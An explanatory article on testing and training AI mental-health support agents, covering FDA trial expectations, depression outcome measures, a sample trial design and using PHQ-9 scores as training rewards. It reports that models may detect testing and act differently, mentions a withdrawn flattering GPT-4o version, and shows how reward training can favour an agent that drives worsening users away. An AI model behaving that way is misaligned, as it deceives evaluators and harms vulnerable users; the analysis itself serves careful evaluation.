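The executive summary describes what the FDA looks for in trials of digital mental health devices, though it is not formal guidance. Researchers should specify their outcomes in advance, and those outcomes should represent a clinically meaningful improvement for the patients being studied. The length of the trial should suit the disorder and the treatment. Because people in behavioural health studies often improve when given a placebo, trials typically compare the device with a sham or an active control that matches it in time spent, look and feel, privacy rules and everything else except the therapeutic element. The FDA also mentions an independent check that the blinding works, done before the main trial begins.

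The therapeutic element of a pill is the drug, but for a support agent it could be a technique, such as planning activities, or the experience of putting a problem into words for an attentive listener. Comparing the agent with a sham agent that listens warmly but teaches nothing would isolate the effect of the technique. If only the listening helped, both groups would improve equally and the agent would fail the trial, even though its users had benefited. A developer therefore has to decide before the trial which of the two to claim the agent provides.

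In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), committee members proposed several comparisons for chatbot trials. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine, suggested a chatbot that only offers relaxation exercises and support. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, said that comparing the chatbot with a waitlist would overstate its benefit. He preferred to give everyone a basic app with advice such as exercising and spending less time on the phone, and to add the chatbot for one group, so that people would not necessarily know which group they were in. But anyone who had read a consent form about an AI chatbot would soon notice if their app did not include one.

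John Torous, the psychiatrist who commented on Therabot's alliance scores, wanted several comparisons, including no treatment, a mindfulness app and a chatbot that talks about the weather. The weather chatbot would hide which group participants were in better than Dorsey's basic app, at least at first. But participants might get bored and leave, and the trial would then be missing more final scores from that group than from the other. A sham agent has to be pleasant enough for people to keep using it, which makes it harder for the real agent to outperform.

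### For and against the PHQ-9

The PHQ-9 has practical advantages that any replacement would need to match. Several of the chatbot trials described earlier used it, so a developer who drops it can no longer compare results with theirs. It is cheap enough to give to everyone at every assessment. It also measures the severity of depression, which payers care about. Karlin cited insurance claims showing that changes in severity go along with changes in the total cost of a patient's care. The FDA, in its question to the committee, gave a measurable reduction in symptoms as its example of a meaningful endpoint.

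Several clinicians at the meeting wanted more than that. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist at the charity Mental Health America, asked for at least some evidence "that is not the PHQ-9". She argued that its score cannot distinguish symptoms of depression from those that point to another diagnosis. This objection is stronger against using the PHQ-9 to select patients than to measure their progress. If an interview has already established that someone has major depression, a falling score is still informative.

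Torous argued that daily functioning would be a far better outcome than the PHQ-9, because the purpose of treatment is to let people do things that matter to them again. He added that the diagnostic manual requires a loss of functioning for a diagnosis of mental illness. The FDA's executive summary uses a looser definition, which requires either significant distress or disability. A trial that measured only functioning would miss the recovery of someone who had been miserable but still went to work and looked after her children.

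As his colleagues added endpoints, Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist, began to worry that nobody would ever get through the approval process. He suggested that companies collect the more elaborate outcomes, such as whether people move more or have more friends, after approval, for perhaps 10% of cases each year. Jackson later agreed that the committee was asking a lot from companies with limited resources.

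Maddox's compromise would save money, but data collected after a product goes on sale would be weaker, because there is usually no randomized comparison group and friendships and activity change for many reasons. A short functioning scale adds only a few minutes to a trial that is already recruiting and randomizing people. Trials should keep the PHQ-9 and include a measure of functioning from the start.

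### Measuring how someone lives

Dorsey proposed counting steps, because a phone can count them automatically and walking is a good sign of general health. Torous expected that language models would soon interpret data from phones and watches to show how well a person is functioning. Step counts are attractive because they do not depend on how someone feels about the agent.

But steps are a crude measure of recovery from depression. If Dana goes to her friends' dinner by car, her phone records almost no steps, but if she paces around the flat at night, the higher count looks like progress. A nurse and an office worker with equally severe depression will have very different counts. An agent could also raise the count by telling everyone to walk more, which might be good for them without relieving their depression. Step counts are reasonable supporting evidence if researchers compare each person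 with their own starting level, but judging an agent mainly by step counts would be risky.

The World Health Organization's Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS 2.0) contains direct questions about functioning. Its 12-question short form covers how much difficulty a person has had over the past 30 days in six areas: understanding and communicating, getting around, self-care, getting along with people, household and work activities, and taking part in community life. Quality-of-life questionnaires partly overlap with WHODAS 2.0 but usually also include questions about satisfaction, so they come closer to measuring mood.

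WHODAS is still a self-report, so a user who wants to make the agent look good can report functioning better than they do. Concrete questions leave less room for this, because someone else could check the answers to "How many days of work did you miss in the past month?" or "How often did you see friends?" The 30-day window also makes the scale slower to show change than the PHQ-9. At the end of a four-week trial, people's answers would include days before the agent had any chance to help.

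Patients' priorities should influence which of these outcomes a trial measures. The FDA considers what patients and caregivers value if researchers collect their views in a structured, scientific way, and notes that patients, caregivers and clinicians may judge the same device differently. At the public hearing, the consultancy Healthsperien asked for evidence on functioning as well as symptoms, and for a formal framework that defines when a generative AI tool counts as working. Such a framework would serve much the same purpose as a core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial in a field reports. Without an agreed standard, each developer can choose the scale that makes its agent look best.

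### What an interviewer adds

In many depression trials, a trained interviewer rather than the patient scores the symptoms, most often on the Hamilton scale or the Montgomery-Åsberg scale (MADRS). The Hamilton scale usually has 17 items, several of them on sleep and bodily symptoms, so an agent that mainly improves sleep can do well on it. The MADRS has ten items, each scored from 0 to 6, and puts more weight on mood and thoughts. Its developers chose items whose scores change with treatment. In a diagnostic interview, the interviewer instead goes through the official criteria to establish whether the person has the disorder.

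| Method | What it adds | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | The patient's own view, comparable across many trials | Depends on how the patient wants to answer |
| Hamilton or MADRS | Follow-up questions, and a rater who need not know the patient's group | Training, interview time, and checks that raters agree with one another |
| Diagnostic interview | Distinguishes depression from other conditions, and shows who has recovered | The longest to carry out, and a yes-or-no result hides partial improvement |
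| WHODAS 2.0 | Difficulties in daily life | Self-reported, and slow to change |

The main advantage of interviews in chatbot trials is that the interviewer can be blinded to which patients used the agent, even though the patients themselves know. An interviewer can also notice that someone who reports feeling "much better" has not left the house all week. Blinding offers only partial protection, since the rater still relies largely on what patients say, and patients sometimes reveal their group by mentioning the app. Researchers can ask patients at the start of each interview not to mention it, and can have a second rater score a recording with any such remarks removed.

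The choice of method affects how large a benefit seems. In the Mirai analysis described earlier, a 9-point drop on the MADRS would count as an improvement if the threshold were based on a clinician's overall impression (about 8 points), but not if it were based on the PHQ-9 (about 11).

Self-report and interviewer-rated scales can also lead to different conclusions about whether an agent works at all. Suppose an agent beats a sham by half a standard deviation on the PHQ-9, which users fill in themselves, but by only a tenth on the MADRS, scored by interviewers who did not know which group each user was in. Users may have overstated their improvement on the PHQ-9, or the agent may have relieved symptoms that the PHQ-9 counts and the MADRS does not. Comparing the items that both scales share, such as sleep, appetite and low mood, would help to decide between these explanations. If those items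 improved on the PHQ-9 but not on the MADRS, overstatement is the more likely explanation.

Interviews matter most when a developer has already used the PHQ-9 as a reward, because it is much harder for the agent to prepare users for an interviewer who asks different questions.

### Harms and long follow-up

Omer Liran, a psychiatrist at Cedars-Sinai, compared the missing safety data to the side effects that researchers record in a drug trial. He listed isolation, fewer friends, worse relationships and AI psychosis (delusions that grow during conversations with a chatbot), and said that in many studies researchers do not even look for them. The PHQ-9 has no questions about these harms, so a user would count as a success if her score improved because she now confides in the agent every evening, even if she has stopped seeing her sister.

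The effect may also depend on the amount of use. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, expected that too little use does nothing, a moderate amount helps and a great deal does harm. The maternal health trial showed that comparing heavy users with light ones cannot settle this. Researchers would have to assign limits at random, for instance by allowing one group 20 minutes a day and another unlimited use.

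Jackson also asked for the false-negative rate, but her example, an alarm about something that was not happening, is a false positive. Developers need both rates because false positives waste clinicians' time and annoy users, while a false negative means the agent missed someone in danger.

The false-negative rate is hard to measure because someone other than the agent has to find the cases it missed. Crises are also rare. If 300 people use an agent in a trial and 5% of them have a crisis, the agent has 15 crises to detect. Even if it detects all 15, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%, because an agent with that rate would detect all 15 about one time in twenty. Developers can add simulated conversations in which a program plays a person in crisis. But Joyce Ho, a computer scientist at Emory University, warned that current models can to some extent detect when someone is testing them,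 and may then behave differently.

Torous thought the follow-up in existing studies far too short. He said much of the research shows that people who used a tool for two days felt better on the third than people who used nothing. Longer trials are difficult because the agent may change before they end. Liran recalled that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that had become absurdly flattering, and said that a therapy product built on the latest version would have flattered its patients in the same way. Dorsey contrasted this with drugs, where everyone can be sure that patients who started on fluoxetine are still taking fluoxetine after 12 weeks.

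### What the FDA has done since

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It describes a possible assessment modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. A device would first go through benchmark tests without patients, and a clinical study would then confirm that it performs as intended. Comments are open until 19 October. According to its web page, the paper is not guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in applications.

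The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the FDA does not seem to want a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. However, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if companies monitored their products closely afterwards. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering how to judge risk over whole realistic conversations, because an exchange can start with information and end with instructions, a change that scoring single replies would miss.

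A pilot programme called TEMPO already allows some products to reach patients before the FDA authorizes them. A manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale (Mondaq, *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins*, 2026). In return, it collects data from ordinary care and applies for authorization later. Up to ten manufacturers can take part in behavioural health, which includes depression and anxiety. The FDA (2026) announced the first participant in July. In August, Limbic said the agency had selected its service Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone while licensed clinicians supervise each patient.

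Data from ordinary care can reveal rare harms and show whether people keep using a service. They are much weaker evidence of benefit because they do not rule out regression to the mean. TEMPO's published terms do not mention a randomized comparison, so a developer who joins the programme would be wise to run a randomized trial alongside it.

### A trial for one imagined agent

Suppose a developer builds a support agent that helps depressed adults plan and carry out small activities, such as a short walk or half an hour at a friend's dinner. The developer claims that this planning relieves depression and wants doctors to prescribe the agent. The following trial would test the claim.

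| Part of the trial | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 360 adults of 22 and over with major depression, a PHQ-9 score of 10 to 19, and no current therapist | Matches the FDA's hypothetical patient and leaves room to improve |
| Exclusions | Only people who need urgent or specialist care, such as those with current mania, psychosis or a high risk of suicide | Anxiety, drinking problems and physical illness are common among the people who would use the agent |
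| Comparator | A sham agent with the same model, design and warmth, which chats about daily life and gives general health advice but never plans activities | Isolates the planning and gives both groups something to hope for |
| Other care | Both groups keep seeing their own doctor, and clinicians supervise both agents | Follows the committee's advice to begin with oversight |
| Primary outcome | MADRS score at 12 weeks | The interviewers do not know who used which agent |
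| Main secondary outcomes | PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WHODAS 2.0 | Comparison with other trials, anxiety, and daily functioning |
| Further secondary outcomes | Days of work missed, how often people see friends, quality of life | Concrete signs that life has changed, and the person's own view of it |
| Assessment times | Start, 6 weeks, 12 weeks, 6 months and 12 months | Access ends at 12 weeks, so the later scores show whether the benefit lasts without the agent |
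| Harm measures | PHQ-9 item 9, a rise of 7 or more points on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on negative effects, and questions about isolation, delusions and difficulty stopping | Researchers find few harms that they do not ask about |
| Data collection | A university team, using its own forms outside the app | Users need not tell the agent that it has failed, and the developer cannot select the results |

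The number of participants follows from the smallest difference worth detecting. If final MADRS scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point advantage over the sham, the approximation used earlier gives

16 × (9 / 3)² = 144 people per group

If 20% do not complete the 12-week interview, the researchers must recruit 180 people per group. A 3-point average is well below the 8 points that counted as an improvement for an individual in the Mirai analysis, so they should also report how many people in each group improved by at least 8 points. Some people in the sham group will improve that much too, so only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the planning.

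With only these two groups, the researchers could not tell whether the sham agent also helps. A developer who can recruit another 180 people should add a third group that receives only usual care. This would show the benefit of having any agent, although people in the third group would know they had missed out on one.

Interviews are the largest expense in this design. Interviewers would see participants at the start, 12 weeks, 6 months and 12 months, and participants would complete only questionnaires at week 6. At 45 minutes each, four interviews with 360 people take 1,080 hours, not counting training and travel. A cheaper version could keep the first two interviews, which confirm the diagnosis and provide the primary outcome, and use questionnaires afterwards. That would halve the interviewing time but make it harder to identify relapses.

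To account for relapse, the researchers should count how many of the 180 people originally assigned to each group were well at 12 weeks and still well at both later interviews. If they compared relapse only among people who had recovered by week 12, the comparison would no longer be randomized, because the people who recovered with the agent may differ from those who recovered with the sham.

Researchers should check the blinding at 12 weeks by asking both participants and interviewers to guess which agent each participant had. If nearly everyone guesses correctly, the PHQ-9 results are less trustworthy than the interviews. Researchers should also record at the start how much improvement participants expect.

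Clinicians who work for neither the developer nor the trial team should read a random sample of conversations from both groups, looking for signs of danger that the automatic alerts missed. A safety board should see every serious event as it happens and have the power to stop the trial. The trial should ask the sham group the questions about harm too, because some people with depression get worse over 12 weeks whatever they use.

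The developer must also freeze the agent, including its underlying model and instructions, for the 12 weeks of treatment. If a safety fix cannot wait, the team records the date and makes the same change to the sham where possible. The result applies to the version tested. After minor changes, the developer could repeat the benchmark tests and run a smaller study, but replacing the underlying model would require a new comparison with the old agent.

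## Using a symptom score as a training reward

A trial tests one fixed version of an agent. Training on symptom scores repeats the measurement many times and changes the agent after each round, so measurement errors influence the agent's behaviour.

### From two questionnaires to one reward

One round of training would go like this:

1. A new user fills in the PHQ-9 before the first conversation.
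2. The user talks to the agent for a fixed period, such as six weeks. The developer stores the conversations, along with the probability the agent gave to each reply it chose.
3. The user fills in the PHQ-9 again, on a form outside the conversation.
4. The developer compares the user's improvement with the improvement expected of someone similar.
5. The developer assigns the difference, as a reward, to the conversations between the two questionnaires.
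6. When enough users have finished, the training algorithm uses the rewards to update the agent's policy.

The formula for step 4 is

reward = observed improvement − improvement expected from the baseline score and covariates

Covariates are other facts that predict how a person's score will change, such as age or medication. Without the subtraction, the largest rewards would go to whatever the agent says to people with high starting scores, because those scores fall furthest anyway.

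Slingshot AI, a New York company, makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, and its data provide realistic numbers. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used it. Their average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.45 (standard deviation 4.95) to 10.78 (5.99) after six weeks. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, which is an assumption, a user who starts at 17 should end at about

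10.78 + 0.6 × (5.99 / 4.95) × (17 − 15.45) = 11.9

The expected improvement is therefore 5.1 points. Dana, whose score fell from 17 to 12, would earn a reward of almost exactly zero. Two other users with the same 5-point drop would earn quite different rewards:

| First score | Score after six weeks | Observed improvement | Expected improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
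| 17 (Dana) | 12 | 5 | 5.1 | −0.1 |
| 22 | 17 | 5 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

These expectations are based on other users of the same agent, so a reward of zero means that the user did about as well as those users' results predicted. The average reward would be zero even for a useless agent. That is acceptable in training, where the reward is only used to identify choices that work better than the agent's usual ones. To find out whether the agent helps at all, the developer needs expectations based on people who did not use it.

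The covariates should be facts recorded before the first conversation. If the developer also adjusted for how often users saw friends in the fourth week, the formula would subtract a benefit the agent may have produced.

If a user fills in the baseline questionnaire carelessly, the reward can have the wrong sign. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 750 Ash users' conversations with their PHQ-9 answers. The conversations directly contradicted the score for 10.1% of users, and for a third of those with minimal scores. 7.1% of users had given the same answer to all nine questions. If a depressed user clicks "not at all" nine times to get to the chat, then answers honestly six weeks later, they will seem to have become much worse, and training will discourage whatever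 the agent said in between.

### One score for 600 replies

If a user has 20 conversations in six weeks and the agent replies 30 times in each, one follow-up score covers 600 replies. Real use can be close to this. Participants in the Ash study averaged 3.17 conversations and 82 messages a week during the first six weeks, or about 19 conversations and just under 500 messages in total. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' simulated user produced a reward after at most ten turns.

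Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the 600 replies affected the outcome. The simplest solution is to give them all the same reward. If Dana recovers, "Good evening" and a remark that annoyed her get the same reward as the suggestion that got her to the dinner. Over enough users, training still favors helpful suggestions, because they appear more often before good outcomes than before bad ones, while greetings appear equally often before both.

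Looking through old conversations for techniques associated with improvement would be quicker, but can mislead about which techniques help. Ash more often encouraged people to seek support from friends and family if they had started out more depressed, with 29% higher odds for each standard deviation increase in baseline PHQ-9 score. People who start out more depressed also tend to end with higher scores, so the encouragement could look harmful even if it helped. Adjusting for the baseline score removes some of this bias, but not the part due to things users reveal only in conversation.

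Reinforcement learning handles this problem better because a language model picks its replies partly at random. In similar situations, it will sometimes suggest calling a friend and sometimes not, so the algorithm can compare the outcomes. The developer stores the probabilities of these choices in step 2 for this comparison.

Symptom scores can show whether a behaviour helps only if the behaviour varies. Hull and colleagues found empathic validation in 97% of the six-turn stretches of conversation they analysed. With so few exceptions, it is hard to tell from the PHQ-9 scores of Ash's users whether validation relieves depression. To find out, a developer would have to make some versions of the agent validate less.

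The delay also slows training. If follow-up takes six weeks and each round uses conversations with the latest version, only eight rounds fit in a year. In the PPO example, an update gained nothing by raising the probability of a phrase from 10% to more than 12%. If every round increased the probability by that same factor of 1.2, it would reach 10% × 1.2⁸ = 43% after a year. The developer might well want to replace the underlying model before then. Reusing older conversations saves time, but they become less informative as the agent changes, because they show the effects of replies it would no longer give.

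Participants in the Ash study filled in the questionnaires every two weeks for the first six weeks. A fortnightly reward would cover about six conversations instead of 19, which makes it easier to identify the ones that helped. But the improvement over two weeks is smaller, while the measurement error is the same. The formula for expected improvement must also account for timing, because PHQ-9 scores in the Ash data fell by about 2.8 points less in weeks three and four than in the first two, after adjusting for differences in use and in how people responded overall. Otherwise, training would favour whatever the agent says to new users.

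### How many users a comparison takes

The earlier approximation for the size of a trial also applies to a comparison of two versions of an agent. With a standard deviation of change of 5 points, and the slightly more exact factor of 15.7 instead of 16, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires these numbers:

| True difference between two versions | Completers per version | Users to enrol per version if 40% return the questionnaire |
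|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 98 | 245 |
| 1 point | 392 | 980 |
| 0.2 points | 9,800 | 24,500 |

The last row matters for credit assignment. A single habit, such as asking about sleep, might change the final score by only 0.2 points. Even if the agent asked about it with a random half of its users and nothing else varied, the developer would need 9,800 completers in each half to detect the effect.

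Adjusting for the baseline score makes rewards fairer but only slightly less noisy. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, as assumed for Ash, the adjustment reduces the spread from 5 points to about 4.8 and the required sample sizes by only 8%.

A developer choosing between two versions can accept more uncertainty than a researcher who has to prove that one is better. If one version really is 1 point better, it will almost certainly have the better average with 392 completers per version. With 50 per version, it will have the better average 84% of the time, and repeated choices at those odds should gradually improve the agent. With one user per version, that falls to 56%. Small comparisons are suitable only for choosing between versions already known to be safe, because 50 users are too few to reveal a rare harm.

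### What the reward should apply to

A developer can attach the reward to single conversations, to users or to whole versions of the agent.

| Reward for | How it works | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | The developer divides a user's improvement among the conversations | Feedback on particular behaviour | Nobody has measured what each conversation contributed |
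| Each user | All replies to a user share one reward | Needs no guess about which conversations mattered | Very slow to separate useful replies from the rest |
| Each version | Users get one of two versions at random, and the developer keeps the one with the better average | Simple, and easy to check | Doesn't show which part of the new version helped |

Rewarding each conversation separately is difficult because a PHQ-9 completed six weeks later doesn't show which conversations helped. Splitting a user's reward equally among their conversations adds no information, and splitting it unequally requires an estimate of each conversation's effect. The unequal rewards are then only as good as those estimates.

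If every conversation earns the full reward from its user's symptom score, someone with 60 conversations influences training three times as much as someone with 20. In the Ash study, the average number of messages a week was 82 and the median was 51, so a minority of heavy users would dominate training. Dividing each reward by the user's number of conversations, or by their number of replies if conversation lengths vary a lot, gives every user the same influence.

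For most developers, comparing whole versions is the best use of real symptom scores. They can train a new version with a faster reward, such as clinicians' judgements of replies, then use PHQ-9 scores to decide whether it should replace the old one. If a service had 10,000 new users a year and 40% returned to complete the questionnaire, the 4,000 responses would be enough for five comparisons that can detect a 1-point difference. Five comparisons are too few to train an agent's phrasing, but enough to reject a version whose replies clinicians rate highly but which doesn't help users.

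### When users do not answer

A 40% return rate may be optimistic for an ordinary app. Tieleman and colleagues cite an analysis of eight remote health studies with more than 100,000 participants, in which people stayed for a median of 5.5 days. They also cite research in which people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner than those who got better.

If a developer trains an agent only on the scores users return, the agent can earn a higher reward by driving away users who get worse. For example, two versions of an agent might each have 100 users, 60 of whom improve by 6 points and return their scores.

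| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The other 40 users | Get worse by 2 points | Get worse by 4 points |
| How many of those 40 reply | 40 | 10 |
| Average improvement among people who reply | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Average improvement among all users | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Version B does more harm, but most of the people it harms delete the app. Their conversations receive no reward, positive or negative, so training never discourages what the agent told them. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to drive people away.

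Inverse-probability weighting can repair the average in some cases. The developer estimates each user's chance of replying and gives each reply a weight of one divided by that chance. Suppose a questionnaire in the second week had already identified the 40 people who were getting worse on version B. A quarter of them replied at the end, so each of those ten replies counts four times:

(60 × 6 − 10 × 4 × 4) / 100 = 2.0

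This average is correct only because the ten people who replied had got worse by as much as the 30 who did not reply. If the ten had got worse by 1 point and the other 30 by 5, the weighted average would be 3.2, version B would beat version A again, and nobody could detect the mistake from the data.

Weighting also fails when nobody in some group replies, because there are no scores to weight. If a few people reply, their weights can become very large. A user with a 2% chance of replying counts as 50 people, so one carelessly completed questionnaire can determine what the agent learns. The estimated chances of replying also go out of date, since a new version of the agent may drive away different people.

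A more reliable solution is to phone a random sample of the users who stopped answering. If researchers reach six of the 30 who left version B, each of those six scores counts five times. This requires no theory about why people stopped answering, as long as those chosen agree to talk, and the developer can put more effort into reaching each person than if it had to contact all 30.

Treating every missing score as a bad outcome would remove the agent's incentive to drive people away, but it would also penalize the agent when users recover and leave. In an earlier version of the Ash paper, 22% of users who stopped having conversations before the sixth week had already improved.

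### What was missing from the Ash data

Hull and colleagues reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 299 people. (The earlier version of the paper analysed 305.) The difference looks like a dropout rate of 83%, but most of it came from exclusions:

| Reason | Records |
|---|---|
| Possibly fraudulent | 563 |
| Declined to take part | 344 |
| Technical problems | 56 |
| Did not meet the entry criteria | 546 |
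| Analysed | 299 |

Exclusions limit the kinds of people to whom the results apply, while dropout can make the results wrong even for the people who took part. The Ash study treats some dropouts as exclusions, because its entry criteria included answering at least one follow-up questionnaire. Anyone who tried Ash once, disliked it and never answered again is missing from the 299 and is not counted as a dropout.

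A developer training on symptom scores has to remove fake accounts because they add random scores to the reward, but doing so could also exclude real users with severe depression. Hull and colleagues' signs of possible fraud included answering the first questionnaire unusually fast and writing "idk" when asked for a goal, and a person with severe depression might do both.

Among the 299, follow-up was quite good for an app:

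| | Start | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with scores | 299 | 217 (73%) | 159 (53%) | 197 (66%) | 185 (62%) |
| Average PHQ-9 | 15.45 | 10.78 | 10.21 | 9.78 | 9.41 |

If the 82 people without a six-week score had not improved, the average improvement of 4.7 points would shrink to 3.4. The study had no control group, and participants needed a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 to enter, so regression to the mean must account for some of the improvement. About a quarter of the participants were also seeing a therapist, and more than a third were taking psychiatric medication.

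Weighting would probably have changed little here. Hull and colleagues tested whether age, income, symptoms and other characteristics predicted who failed to complete the questionnaires, and found no significant predictors. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a link with symptoms. For the last PHQ-9 score during treatment, the odds ratio for not completing the questionnaires was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.18. If this is the ratio per point, it implies about 40% higher odds of not answering for a person who scored 5 points higher, and the upper end of the interval implies more than double the odds.

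When the researchers grouped participants by how their symptoms changed, they used a statistical model that allowed for people dropping out because they were not improving. A model without that possibility fitted better by a standard criterion, but they rejected it because they considered such dropout plausible. This was a judgement call, because only the missing scores could show which model was right. In the resulting analysis, 57% of participants belonged to a group that hardly improved.

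### An algorithm that allocated pain therapy

Reinforcement learning from patients' reports has worked on a smaller problem. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman et al., 2022) tested it on CBT for chronic back pain among US veterans. The algorithm recommended therapy sessions but did not talk to patients. Each week it chose one of three options for each patient: a 45-minute phone call with a therapist, a 15-minute one, or an automated call with a recorded message from the therapist.

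The trial randomized 278 patients to this system or to ten weekly 45-minute calls, according to the abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News. After three months, the algorithm's group scored 0.72 points lower than the standard therapy group on a 24-point disability scale (95% interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher), which met the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard therapy. After six months, 37% of the algorithm's group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard therapy group. The algorithm's group also needed less than half as much therapist time, and 82% of them completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of the standard therapy group.

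In a protocol with the same title, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) describe how the system was meant to learn. Patients would report their pedometer step counts, practice of CBT skills and pain-related functioning in a daily automated call. The planned reward was the step count rather than a symptom score, because the researchers wanted an objective measure of what patients could do. An algorithm called LinUCB would predict the reward for each type of session from the patient's reports and from the results of similar patients. In its standard form, it then picks the option with the highest value of

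predicted reward + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus makes the algorithm try options it knows little about, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

The algorithm chose among only three types of session, so each one came up often. To give it more data to learn from, the trial assigned 1.4 patients to the algorithm's group for every patient in the other, which put about 162 patients in the algorithm's group. If it made nine weekly choices for each patient after a standard first session, it made nearly 1,500 decisions, an average of almost 500 per session type. It also received up to seven daily reports after each decision.

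A support agent faces a far larger problem. Even if it could only offer comfort, ask a question or make a suggestion in each reply, a conversation with 30 replies could go 3³⁰ ways, or about 206 trillion. The real number is higher because a language model also chooses the words, and the PHQ-9 score isn't available until weeks later.

The protocol also treated missing data cautiously. In the simulations that preceded the trial, patients who missed more reports moved more slowly to the cheaper sessions. If a patient missed more than half of the calls in two weeks, staff would phone them. A panel of experts could also restrict the algorithm's choices, for instance by requiring two long sessions after a patient's activity had dropped sharply two weeks in a row. A support agent could likewise offer more human contact to users who stop responding.

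The trial does not show how much the algorithm's learning contributed. The comparison group had only long sessions, so the result could mean that shorter sessions are enough for many patients, regardless of how they are allocated. A third group with randomly chosen session types would have tested this. The protocol did include a planned comparison between patients who enrolled early and those who enrolled later, when the algorithm should have had more data to learn from.

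*An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* describes a similar system for 228 emergency department patients who had recently misused opioid painkillers. Each week, an algorithm chose between a short recorded message, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. It was rewarded for lowering a risk score based on the behaviour patients reported in automated calls, and it learned from 2,439 weekly interactions.

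Developers of support agents could simplify the training problem by leaving the language model unchanged and having an algorithm choose, every two weeks, whether the agent works with a user on sleep, activities or worrying thoughts. The PHQ-9 score would then serve as the reward for one choice among three rather than for hundreds of replies. This would not make the agent better at conversation, but it might learn which kind of help to offer to which users.

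### What Slingshot says it rewards

Ash's developers describe a reward built from faster signals. The most detailed account is Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a promotional article by the company that provides Slingshot's computing power. It lists three sources:

- a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts, which has the greatest weight
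- signals from users, including ratings, returning to the app and the language they use
- a general language model that compares replies

The article names no symptom score among them. Consistent with this, Hull and colleagues report that Slingshot first trained the model on therapy transcripts and other mental health material, then shaped its behaviour with clinicians' annotations and human feedback on its replies. By September 2026, the company had collected 15,500 such annotations.

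Nebius claims that the experts' comparisons ensure that Ash's actions fit good long-term clinical outcomes, but they can't ensure this because a clinician who compares two replies is only predicting which would help more. Clinicians probably recognize a bad reply more reliably than a mood classifier does, and they may prefer a reply that challenges the user. Slingshot could test their predictions by randomly assigning users to versions of Ash trained on different amounts of clinician feedback and comparing the groups' PHQ-9 scores.

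Returning to the app is harder to interpret. In the Ash study, people in the improving groups tended to improve more in the fortnights when they used Ash more. But in the largest group, which hardly improved, one standard deviation of extra use went with 0.8 points less improvement on the PHQ-9 over a fortnight. People may have used Ash more when they felt worse, and the researchers had formed the groups partly from the same scores. Still, a reward for returning would be the same whether a user came back because she was recovering or because she was not.

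Slingshot has also trained a language model directly on real PHQ-9 scores, but to estimate them rather than lower them. Tieleman and colleagues' model uses a user's first week of conversation with Ash to estimate what their PHQ-9 score was before the first chat. For 422 users not included in its training data, its estimates were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with roughly 5 for always guessing the average score.

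The model systematically overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones, and it placed only 40% of severely depressed users in the severe band. If its estimates of change shrank in the same way, a real 10-point recovery would look much smaller. The researchers say the model needs to be tested against changes in the same user over time before it can trigger alerts about deterioration. A reward would need the same test, because it would depend entirely on changes in a user's score.

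## Stand-ins for scores that arrive too late

If training has to wait six weeks for each batch of PHQ-9 scores, a developer can complete only about eight rounds a year. Medical researchers often face longer delays, so they use surrogate outcomes, which are early measures used in place of the later ones they are supposed to predict. Cancer trials, for example, may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. For a support agent, early measures could come from questions in the first week, the text of the conversations, or a simulated patient that fills in the PHQ-9 immediately.

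### Predicting the score from the first week

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measures into one prediction. Their method needs two groups of people. For a support agent, one group would be past users, whose early answers and six-week PHQ-9 scores the developer already has. The other would be new users, randomly assigned to the old or the new version, who have given only their early answers so far. The surrogate index is the average outcome of past users who resemble a given new user:

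surrogate index = E[later outcome | early measures, baseline facts]

Here E means the average, and the bar means "among people with these". The developer calculates the index for every new user. The difference between the two versions' average indices estimates the difference in their six-week scores.

This estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing that affects the outcome also affects which version a new user gets, apart from baseline facts the developer adjusts for. Random assignment guarantees this.
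- Surrogacy, a criterion that Prentice proposed in 1989: among people with the same early measures and baseline facts, knowing which version they used says nothing more about their outcome.
- Comparability: new users end up with the same outcomes, on average, as past users with the same early measures and baseline facts.

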